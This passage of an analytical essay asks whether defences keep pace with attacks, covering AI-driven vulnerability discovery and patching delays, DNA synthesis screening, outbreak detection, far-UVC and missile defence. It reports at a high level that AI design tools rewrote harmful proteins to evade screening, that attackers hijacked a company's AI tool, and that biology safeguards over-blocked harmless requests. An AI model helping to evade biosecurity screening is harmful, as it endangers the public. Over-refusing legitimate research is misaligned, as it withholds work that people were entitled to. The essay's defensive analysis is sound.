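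The search for vulnerabilities went very well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic also used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. When security firms checked 1,752 of those, 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

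Repairs went slowly. Of 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers had patched 75, or about 14 percent. Anthropic said the number was low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed, and partly because some repairs happen without an announcement. It also admitted that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

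A person has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a repair that does not break anything else. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Maintainers had already been receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Organisations that repair their own code are much quicker because, unlike outsiders, they don't have to persuade a busy stranger that a flaw is real before it gets fixed. Business customers used a different Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November.

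### How much did Glasswing achieve?

Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier 2026) and rejected the common view that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He welcomed the findings but noted that almost none had led to a patch, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. That objection is fair, though publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The post gives no evidence for his claim about other models.

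The research group Epoch AI examined that claim the same month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. So Schneier may have been right about finding flaws, which was Glasswing's main purpose, but the danger had still increased.

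VulnCheck has followed the public records most closely. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that had both. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of these flaws as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The article also reported that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs while its detailed ledger listed 202. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 repairs. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about half a percent of the year's total, and attackers had used two of them.

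Maintainers had never heard of most of the 37,966 findings, so it is not quite right to compare the 217 repairs with that total, as Garrity did in calling the ratio "a staggering failure". The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), together with the later count of repairs, show where the findings were held up.

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of all candidates |
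|---|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 | 100% |
| Outside reviewers checked it | 6,376 | 17% |
| Reviewers confirmed it | 6,009 | 16% |
| Anthropic told the maintainer | 5,087 | 13% |
| Maintainers had patched it (reported 30 November) | 629 | 1.7% |

The biggest loss comes at the first step, before any maintainer is involved. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The true share may be higher, since VulnCheck found an apparent error in the ledger that inflates the number reported. The rise from 217 repairs to 629 within a month probably reflects late bookkeeping more than a burst of work, and the higher figure comes from a brief news item. Even that figure would mean that seven in eight reported flaws were still open or had no confirmed repair.

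Anthropic has tried to ease the bottlenecks. In June it extended Glasswing beyond the first partners (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). In October it merged the project with another access scheme into three tiers, although experts said that repair remained the bottleneck (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic offered free scans whose results go straight to projects that ask for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The results no longer wait for outside review, but maintainers have to check them instead. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess.

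Delay creates a further risk when several people have similar tools. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. The old limit was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find a flaw for months, which Anthropic no longer believes. Duplicate findings in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which fits this view. As in the model of a hundred flaws, more overlap should help the defenders, but only if they repair the flaws they find before others find them too.

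Another approach is to remove code that attackers could reach, so that its flaws no longer matter, including those nobody has found yet. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude flagged 493 such opportunities in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake said there that reducing the attack surface "is the one thing that reliably works".

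### The organisations that patch last

Organisations seem to be getting slower at installing patches. Verizon's yearly study of security breaches covered more than 22,000 cases in 2026. According to Simulint's summary, *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026), organisations had fully repaired 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to patch rose to 43 days. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, more than by any other route.

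The median patching time of 43 days is shorter than VulnCheck's median of 80 days to exploitation, so a typical organisation patches a typical exploited flaw in time. But half of all patching takes longer than 43 days, and about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now tells federal bodies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

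Many operators cannot work at that speed. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial control systems, the equipment behind power grids, water treatment and factories. Only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a staff shortage, and nearly half feared having to stop operations. Some of their machines are so old that the makers no longer issue patches. Glasswing's first partners were mostly ordinary software companies and did not appear to include the main manufacturers of industrial equipment.

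Their caution has some basis. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours after a telecommunications failure, and airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights. Edwards (2026), in *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*, reported that officials saw no sign of an attack and pointed to routine maintenance. Microsoft and several banks had outages the same week. The White House blamed separate failures in patching and upgrading, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026). As AI finds more flaws, businesses will have to upgrade ageing systems more often, which Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects many to struggle to do. Each upgrade carries a small risk of an outage, so beyond some point, which nobody seems to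 have measured, faster patching could do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

Patching would not have been enough to prevent the largest theft of 2026. In late October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months deceiving people and also took control of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element. The sum is more than a third of all the losses that complainants reported to the FBI in 2024. One patient and well-funded attacker can still change the yearly total substantially, and the tools a company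 adopts for its work can themselves need guarding.

### Dangers that nobody can patch

Computer security has done well mainly at recovering from attacks. Maersk lost nearly its whole network but was working again within two weeks, because it could copy clean software onto new machines. Once a software maker has written a patch, it can send it to a billion devices at almost no cost. But a vaccine has to reach each person separately, and people who die can't be restored from a backup. A record of frequent failure and quick repair is therefore weak evidence about how well we can handle dangers where the first failure can't be repaired.

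Defenders of software can also practise on the same programs they need to protect. The teams in DARPA's contest could attack a program thousands of times, break it and start again. Kurzweil recognised this difference in 2003, when he told Congress that existing rules and ethical standards made it impossible to test defences against bioterrorist agents on humans. Software makers can also rewrite the target, as the projects that removed exposed code did, whereas nobody rewrites the human body in that way.

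The attackers' motives may matter as much as any of this. Ransomware gangs need victims who survive and pay, and cryptocurrency thieves need a market where they can sell what they steal. Much of the restraint attackers have shown so far comes from wanting money, and an attacker who wanted deaths would not have that reason to hold back. NotPetya, whose makers wanted destruction, cost far more than a typical ransomware attack.

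Kurzweil's remaining argument is that society would respond much more strongly to a lethal threat. Hospitals offer a small test of this, because a computer failure there can kill. If he was right, they should be among the best defended places, but IAPS lists them with public utilities among the critical organisations that find patching hardest, because they are short of resources and cannot easily switch their systems off. The test is weak, since the deaths so far number in the dozens and are hard to see, and a threat to millions might bring a different response. But WannaCry showed in 2017 that a worm could shut down hospital services across a country, and seven years later criminals could still disrupt blood tests in London.

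## Can protection against engineered disease keep up?

Kurzweil's doubts about biotechnology rested on drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines, but "a bioterrorist does not need to put his 'innovations' through the FDA," he told Congress in 2003. In a piece for Edge, he wrote that biology would need to move as fast as the unregulated software industry. He complained that one death in a gene-therapy trial could halt the whole field, while the millions waiting for treatment carried little political weight.

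He wanted defenders to build drugs that work against many viruses and a system for producing antivirals rapidly. He told Congress there would be no time to develop a separate countermeasure for each new virus, so he asked for the broader drugs, which he said scientists were close to having. He described the production system in his lecture of July 2005. That October he and Joy, though opponents, together called for a new Manhattan Project against biological viruses.

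Broad antivirals have come more slowly than he expected. By 2016 regulators had approved 90 antiviral drugs, but these treated only nine diseases, and more than 200 viruses infect people. He had placed some of his hopes in RNA interference, but its first approved drug, in 2018, was for a rare inherited disease, and none of the RNA interference drugs approved by the end of 2025 treats a viral infection. Pfizer's Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, reached patients almost two years after scientists published the virus's genome, even though the company's chemists could start from earlier work on SARS. In 2022 the US National Institutes of Health set up a $577 million programme to find drugs against whole families of dangerous viruses, and in March 2025 it cut off the funding.

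Regulators, however, have moved some way towards his position. Since 2002 the FDA has accepted evidence from animals when a human trial would be unethical, and a 2004 law lets it authorise a product in an emergency before full approval. The FDA relied on animal evidence in 2018 to approve tecovirimat, a drug against smallpox. Researchers later tested the drug on patients with mpox, a related disease, and two trials in 2024 found that it did not heal their lesions any faster. Tecovirimat may still work against smallpox, but the mpox results suggest that approving a drug without human trials can leave serious doubt about whether it works.

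The nearest thing to his rapid-response system is the mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna finalised its vaccine's design within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March. In December, Britain and then the United States authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. This took about eleven months from the publication of the genome, far faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease.

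The FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's application, so paperwork took up very little of the eleven months. Testing took most of the time, including a wait of about 15 weeks for enough volunteers in the final trial to catch the disease. Kurzweil's complaint therefore applies mainly to the demand for proof, which there are good reasons to make. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them a paralysing nerve disorder. The same rate among five billion people would mean 50,000 cases. A society facing a virus that kills a third of its victims would gladly accept that risk, but it might have to decide before it knew how deadly the virus was.

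### How far a virus can spread in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of the discovery of a pandemic threat. That would be less than a third of the time the Covid-19 vaccine took. But if 100 people have a virus and the number doubles every four days, 100 days of unchecked spread would mean 25 doublings and about 3.4 billion people infected. A real outbreak would slow down before then, as people became immune or stayed at home.

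Something close to this happened with the omicron variant of Covid-19. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that 100 days after scientists first sequenced omicron, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. Vaccine makers already had factories and an approved design to modify, but the United States took more than nine months to authorise a version adapted to omicron. The vaccine makers might have hurried more if the old vaccine had no longer prevented most severe illness.

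Delays also continue after a vaccine is authorised. Pfizer expected to make at most 50 million doses by the end of 2020, enough for 25 million people. Half the world's population had to wait until late 2021 for a first dose, and designing the vaccine faster would have shortened that wait by only days.

Natural outbreaks usually begin in one place, but an attacker could leave defenders less time by releasing a virus in several airports at once. An outbreak that starts with 10,000 infections instead of 100 reaches any given size about 27 days sooner, which takes away more than a quarter of the defenders' 100 days. The attacker could also pick a virus that existing drugs and vaccines don't stop, and a new vaccine may be hard to develop, since four decades of work still haven't produced one against HIV.

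Slowing the spread so that infections take twice as long to double helps as much as delivering the vaccine in half the time, because either change halves the number of doublings before the vaccine arrives. The table assumes that each infected person infects about 2.4 others, on average five days later, which gives a doubling time of four days.

| Share of transmission blocked | Doubling time | Infections after 100 days, starting from 100 |
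|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 3.4 billion |
| 20% | 5.4 days | 39 million |
| 35% | 8 days | 600,000 |
| 50% | 20 days | 3,200 |
| More than 58% | None, because the outbreak shrinks | Fewer than 100 |

Blocking half of transmission from the first day turns a worldwide catastrophe into an outbreak that a single city could handle. No government would manage that everywhere on the first day, and a more contagious disease would require blocking a much larger share. Someone with measles infects perhaps 15 others in a population without immunity, so defenders would have to block more than 93 percent of transmission to make the outbreak shrink.

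Vaccines can still save many lives. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use, and later that meeting the 100-day target would have saved about eight million more lives. Vaccines can also end an epidemic that other measures have slowed, and protect people from a second or third wave. But a vaccine that does not exist when a fast-spreading virus appears will arrive too late for most people in the first wave. If that wave killed enough of the people who run power stations and deliver food, there might be nobody to distribute the vaccine.

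Progress toward the target has been uneven. Rwanda began giving people an experimental vaccine nine days after declaring an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024, and Uganda took four days to start a vaccine trial against a form of Ebola in 2025. Both outbreaks were small, and scientists had already developed the vaccines. By the end of 2025 nobody had met the target for a new disease. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

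### Keeping dangerous DNA from attackers

Esvelt doubts that medicine can ever be a reliable defence against a deliberate pandemic. He proposes instead to delay the spread of the means to cause one, detect any outbreak early, and defend people by preventing infection.

He estimated in 2022 that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. Nobody had yet credibly identified a virus that would start a new pandemic, so they had no such virus to assemble, but he feared that well-meaning researchers would soon publish one. He also sorted possible attackers by whether threats of punishment would stop them, and thought deterrence useless against those he calls zealots, who want mass death for its own sake. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that put a graduate-trained virologist in charge of its biological weapons. Those weapons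 failed, and the cult used nerve gas when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The failure of a program led by a trained virologist is a reason to think that 30,000 overstates how many people could succeed.

Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and verifying who the customer is. Esvelt thinks secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. In the formula for many attackers, a hundredfold reduction would divide the number of capable people by 100, enough to offset two tenfold increases in that number.

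Screening DNA orders works only if every supplier does it, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. An industry group has screened its members' orders for years, but Esvelt notes that companies outside it are easy to find. When his laboratory tested 38 suppliers in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, 36 filled orders that good screening should have stopped. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025.

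Screening also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues in a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they spent months working with the software's makers on a fix, which they then distributed to suppliers. The improved software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

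This is Kurzweil's pattern at its best. Defenders found the weakness first, kept it quiet and repaired it, as a good software company would. But the repaired software still missed about three percent, and the repair helps only the companies that install it. The next weakness may also be harder to find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents already outperform the median human expert on a group of tasks that includes getting around screening.

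### Noticing an outbreak that nobody is looking for

By the same calculation as for airports, defenders gain about 27 days if they notice an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000. Most monitoring looks for known germs, which is cheap and sensitive but can miss a new one. Metagenomic monitoring reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or the filter of an aircraft's ventilation system, and searches for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. It doesn't need a list of threats, because the genetic material of any pandemic germ becomes more common as the germ spreads.

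Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under a billion dollars a year, and that a basic network at the world's busiest airports would cost perhaps tens of millions. The method would be most valuable against a virus that spreads while its victims still feel well, because clinics cannot report such an epidemic. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

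Sewage monitoring gains less time against a fast virus. A sequence has to become fairly common in sewage before anyone can see it growing. If collecting and analysing a sample then takes ten days, an outbreak that doubles every four days grows almost sixfold during the wait. Analysts must also decide whether an unfamiliar sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or a harmless one. Early warning gains time only if a government trusts the laboratory's findings and acts on them before people start dying.

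Much of this exists on a small scale. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has tested volunteers arriving at airports since 2021 and has since begun testing wastewater from aircraft. Its national sewage network mainly looks for particular germs. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, has turned his proposed "nucleic acid observatory" into SecureBio Detection, a group that analyses wastewater from American cities. These programmes are much more limited than the daily worldwide monitoring he proposed.

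### Masks, clean air and germ-killing light

Pathogen-agnostic defences work against any germ, including one that nobody has identified. A good mask, for example, would filter an engineered virus as well as a natural one of the same size. These defences suit Kurzweil's argument better than vaccines do because they do not have to be reinvented for each new danger, and engineers can test them on common colds.

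Esvelt's first priority is to keep society running. He estimates that about a tenth of Americans provide food, water, power, policing and health care, and he wants each of them to have a respirator that pumps filtered air over the nose and mouth. It would have to be comfortable enough to wear for a whole shift and reliable enough that a nurse or driver would go to work during a plague with a 90 percent death rate. He thought such a device needed no scientific breakthrough, but no company was making one in 2022.

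He also worked out how effective a respirator would need to be. Someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of virus. An excellent filtered respirator would reduce this to between one and six, which could still infect the wearer, so he suggests adding germicidal light inside the device. He puts the cost of a stockpile at less than $300 per person for a seventh of the population. If that is the price of equipping each worker, the United States would make a one-time payment of roughly $14 billion, about what two years of the biodefence plan that Kurzweil called too small would cost.

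Existing stockpiles are not reassuring. In early 2020 the American government held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials thought that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, roughly 300 times as many. The stockpile was this small even though the masks are simple and factories had made them for decades.

Masks protect only people who wear them. In a large trial in Bangladesh, researchers promoted masks in randomly chosen villages and raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13 to 42 percent. In villages that received surgical masks, confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 fell by 11 percent. The effect would presumably be larger with better masks and more wearers, and fear of a deadlier virus would make people more willing to wear them. That fear would not help against a virus people didn't know about.

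Air cleaning works whether or not people cooperate. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible pupils in Pennsylvania classrooms with ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling caught the disease, compared with 54 percent in rooms without lamps. Later school trials found much weaker effects, probably because children also infected one another on buses and at home. Cleaning the air in a building protects people only while they are inside, so slowing an epidemic requires doing it in a large number of buildings.

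Ordinary germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so engineers point them at the ceiling. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength and is absorbed by the outer layer of the skin and the film of tears on the eye, so it may be safe to shine directly on people. According to Esvelt, a dose of one or two millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) removes about 90 percent of airborne germs. An American safety body allows 478 mJ/cm² on the skin over a day. A lamp that spread this dose over eight hours would remove 90 percent of the germs every one to two minutes, much faster than normal ventilation.

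It would still be too slow to protect two people talking face to face. Esvelt wants a millijoule every second for that, or 28,800 over eight hours, which is 60 times the limit. He suggests lamps that switch on only when somebody speaks or coughs. The average person talks for about 6,400 seconds a day, so even these lamps might deliver 13 times the present limit if all the talking took place under them. He believes that research may show much higher doses to be safe. Until it does, far-UVC is a way to clean rooms, and he accepts that today's lamps alone would probably not contain a virus as contagious as measles.

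Unlike vaccines against hypothetical viruses, clean air has economic benefits even in ordinary years. Esvelt estimates that infectious disease costs the United States about $2,000 per worker annually, and he expects employers to buy lamps that prevent it. But at his prices, lighting 100 square metres costs $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If ten people work there, their illnesses cost about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of all their infections, including those they catch at home, to pay for themselves. He is counting on far-UVC LEDs, which would have to become about 50 times more efficient to compete.

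There is also little evidence yet that such equipment reduces illness in everyday use. An Australian trial published in 2025 put ultraviolet air cleaners in the shared spaces of homes for older people. Residents had about nine percent fewer respiratory infections, but chance could easily explain the difference. An American engineering society issued a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but owners are mostly not required to follow it, and far-UVC lamps remain rare.

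Weak measures can add up, though. If masks block 30 percent of transmission and cleaner air blocks 30 percent of what remains, together they block 51 percent. In the table, that is enough to hold an outbreak to a few thousand infections while scientists finish a vaccine.

### What AI has changed so far

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus, using harmless materials and with no training. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters turned off.

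Of the 77 people with AI, four completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a combined analysis of all the tasks suggested that AI raised success by about 40 percent, again with a wide margin of error. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

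Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause, which was that the AI models had often given wrong advice, even on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is rather poor evidence about the present, though it remains good evidence about mid-2025. AI already helps novices a great deal on purely computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

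AI companies have since become more cautious. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its most capable models as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which it called a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed only the lower threshold, but said it was somewhat uncertain.

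The second judgement matters more, because existing vaccines and drugs might not work against a novel weapon, and it is also harder to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for it, pointed out that Anthropic relies heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour, and knew of no new automated test for the higher threshold since May. In November Anthropic reached the same judgement about the next version, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

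The safeguards on these models revive Kurzweil's complaint about regulation, because a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks many from people working on treatments. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the number of blocked biology requests to its public model by about 85 percent because so many had been harmless. It continued to block work in virology and toxicology, although virologists are among the people defenders most need. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which lets biomedical organisations apply for a version with fewer restrictions. If the checks on applicants work, this could favour defenders in a way that equal access to knowledge does not.

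Nobody can measure how much all this changes the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but an OpenAI model did it within months, in a test the researchers ran with SecureBio.

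*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds a similar increase by multiplying estimates for each step of an attack. If AI enabled another ten percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan, the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

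In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group in the novice trial to finish the core tasks, but only 5 percent did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They had underestimated AI's progress on a written test but overestimated what people could do with it in a lab, so it's hard to say whether their estimates of an epidemic are likely to be too high or too low.

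In the 2025 survey, experts also estimated how far protection could offset the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with strong safeguards on AI models and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The two measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 4 percent with both measures, compared with 12 percent without them and 3 percent if AI had never added to the danger.

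Measured by expected harm, defence in that scenario very nearly keeps pace, but the experts assumed that governments and companies had put both measures in place. By the end of 2025, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force requiring every supplier to screen. The scenario's AI safeguards also included keeping the most advanced models closed. They offer no protection against a capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters.

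## Can the odds be read from the nuclear record or from expert forecasts?

Estimates of the risk of engineered epidemics rest mostly on opinion, because there is so little history to draw on. Nuclear weapons have a longer record: nine countries now have them, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Kurzweil recalled in 2024 that most people around him in his youth thought nuclear war was almost inevitable. He took its absence as a sign that people can also handle biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI responsibly. He credited wisdom, whereas in 2003 he had credited the defenders' greater resources. Whether the example applies to these technologies depends on what prevented nuclear war, which was not missile defense.

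### Why missiles still get through

The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost at about $400 billion and concludes that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. The physicists considered only North Korea, whose missiles are far fewer and simpler than Russia's or China's, and still expected American defences to remain poor for 15 years.

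A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, then the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. The main American system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which are meant to hit the warhead while it coasts. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon with a metallic coating follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many of these balloons and hide the warhead inside one. The atmosphere doesn't strip the decoys away until about the last ten seconds.

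In 20 tests since 1999, the interceptors hit their targets 11 times. Those tests were easier than a real attack because the testers made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor data on the difference beforehand.

The other difficulty is the number of interceptors needed. Suppose that each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success and that the defenders fire four at every warhead. If the interceptors fail independently, they stop a given warhead 96 percent of the time, but the chance of stopping all of ten warheads is only 66 percent. The real odds are probably worse, because a single design flaw could make all four interceptors miss. Firing at ten warheads also uses 40 of the defenders' 44 interceptors. If each missile also releases one convincing decoy, they need 80.

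Defenders could avoid the decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning. An interceptor has to be close by to do that in time, and one in orbit is usually over some other part of the world. The American Physical Society estimates that it would take about 400 orbiting interceptors to be sure of having one in range of a single liquid-fuelled missile. Countering ten faster-burning solid-fuelled missiles would take about 16,000, or 36,000 if commanders had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

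In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set out a test for missile defences. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), they had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences must cost less than adding the offensive weapons they counter. Otherwise an attacker can always afford to build enough weapons to overwhelm the defence. Defences also had to be survivable because, as TIME reported him saying, vulnerable ones would themselves be tempting targets for a first strike.

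Orbiting interceptors fail the cost test badly. An additional North Korean missile might cost $20 million, and the American Physical Society estimates that countering it would cost the defender about 1,000 times as much. Cheaper rockets could cut the defender's cost by a factor of ten or more, but that would still leave a ratio of up to 100 to one. These ratios are rare estimates of the *k* missing from Kurzweil's argument about resources. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the higher ratio would about cancel that advantage. The United States has no comparable economic advantage over Russia or China.

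Defenses protect better against weaker weapons. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, around half failed on their own, and the defenders probably stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. The damage was minimal. If one of the missiles that got through had carried a nuclear warhead to a city, the same rate of interception would not have prevented a catastrophe.

President Trump has nevertheless ordered a national shield called Golden Dome. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he first priced it at $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space accounting for 60 percent. The estimate was for an illustrative design, not the administration's own plan.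 The design's 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The space layer alone would therefore cost about $70 billion for each target it could engage at once, and a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system.

The programme is at an early stage, and its first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August. By October its stated purpose was fairly narrow, judging by the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). (A decapitation attack aims to kill a country's leaders.) In November Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request, according to Lawrence's *Appropriators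 slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion for it. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the programme's deputy director said that work was continuing on money already committed. A limited system could be worth having, because stopping even one missile launched by accident might save a city, but it would not show that defence had kept pace with nuclear weapons.

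### What did prevent nuclear war?

Hendrycks and colleagues credit deterrence with part of the success. A government that expects to be destroyed in return has a strong reason not to launch its missiles first. Deterrence works only if retaliation can get through, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, deliberately leaving their own populations exposed.

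The treaty also addressed a fear that shields would speed up the arms race. A week after Nitze's speech, the deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Dam, noted privately that the Soviets were arguing they would have to build more missiles if Reagan's shield went ahead (the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces his words). The United States left the treaty in 2002. Russia has since announced new weapons designed to get around American defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. Both have other motives too, but in this case defence may well have increased the danger.

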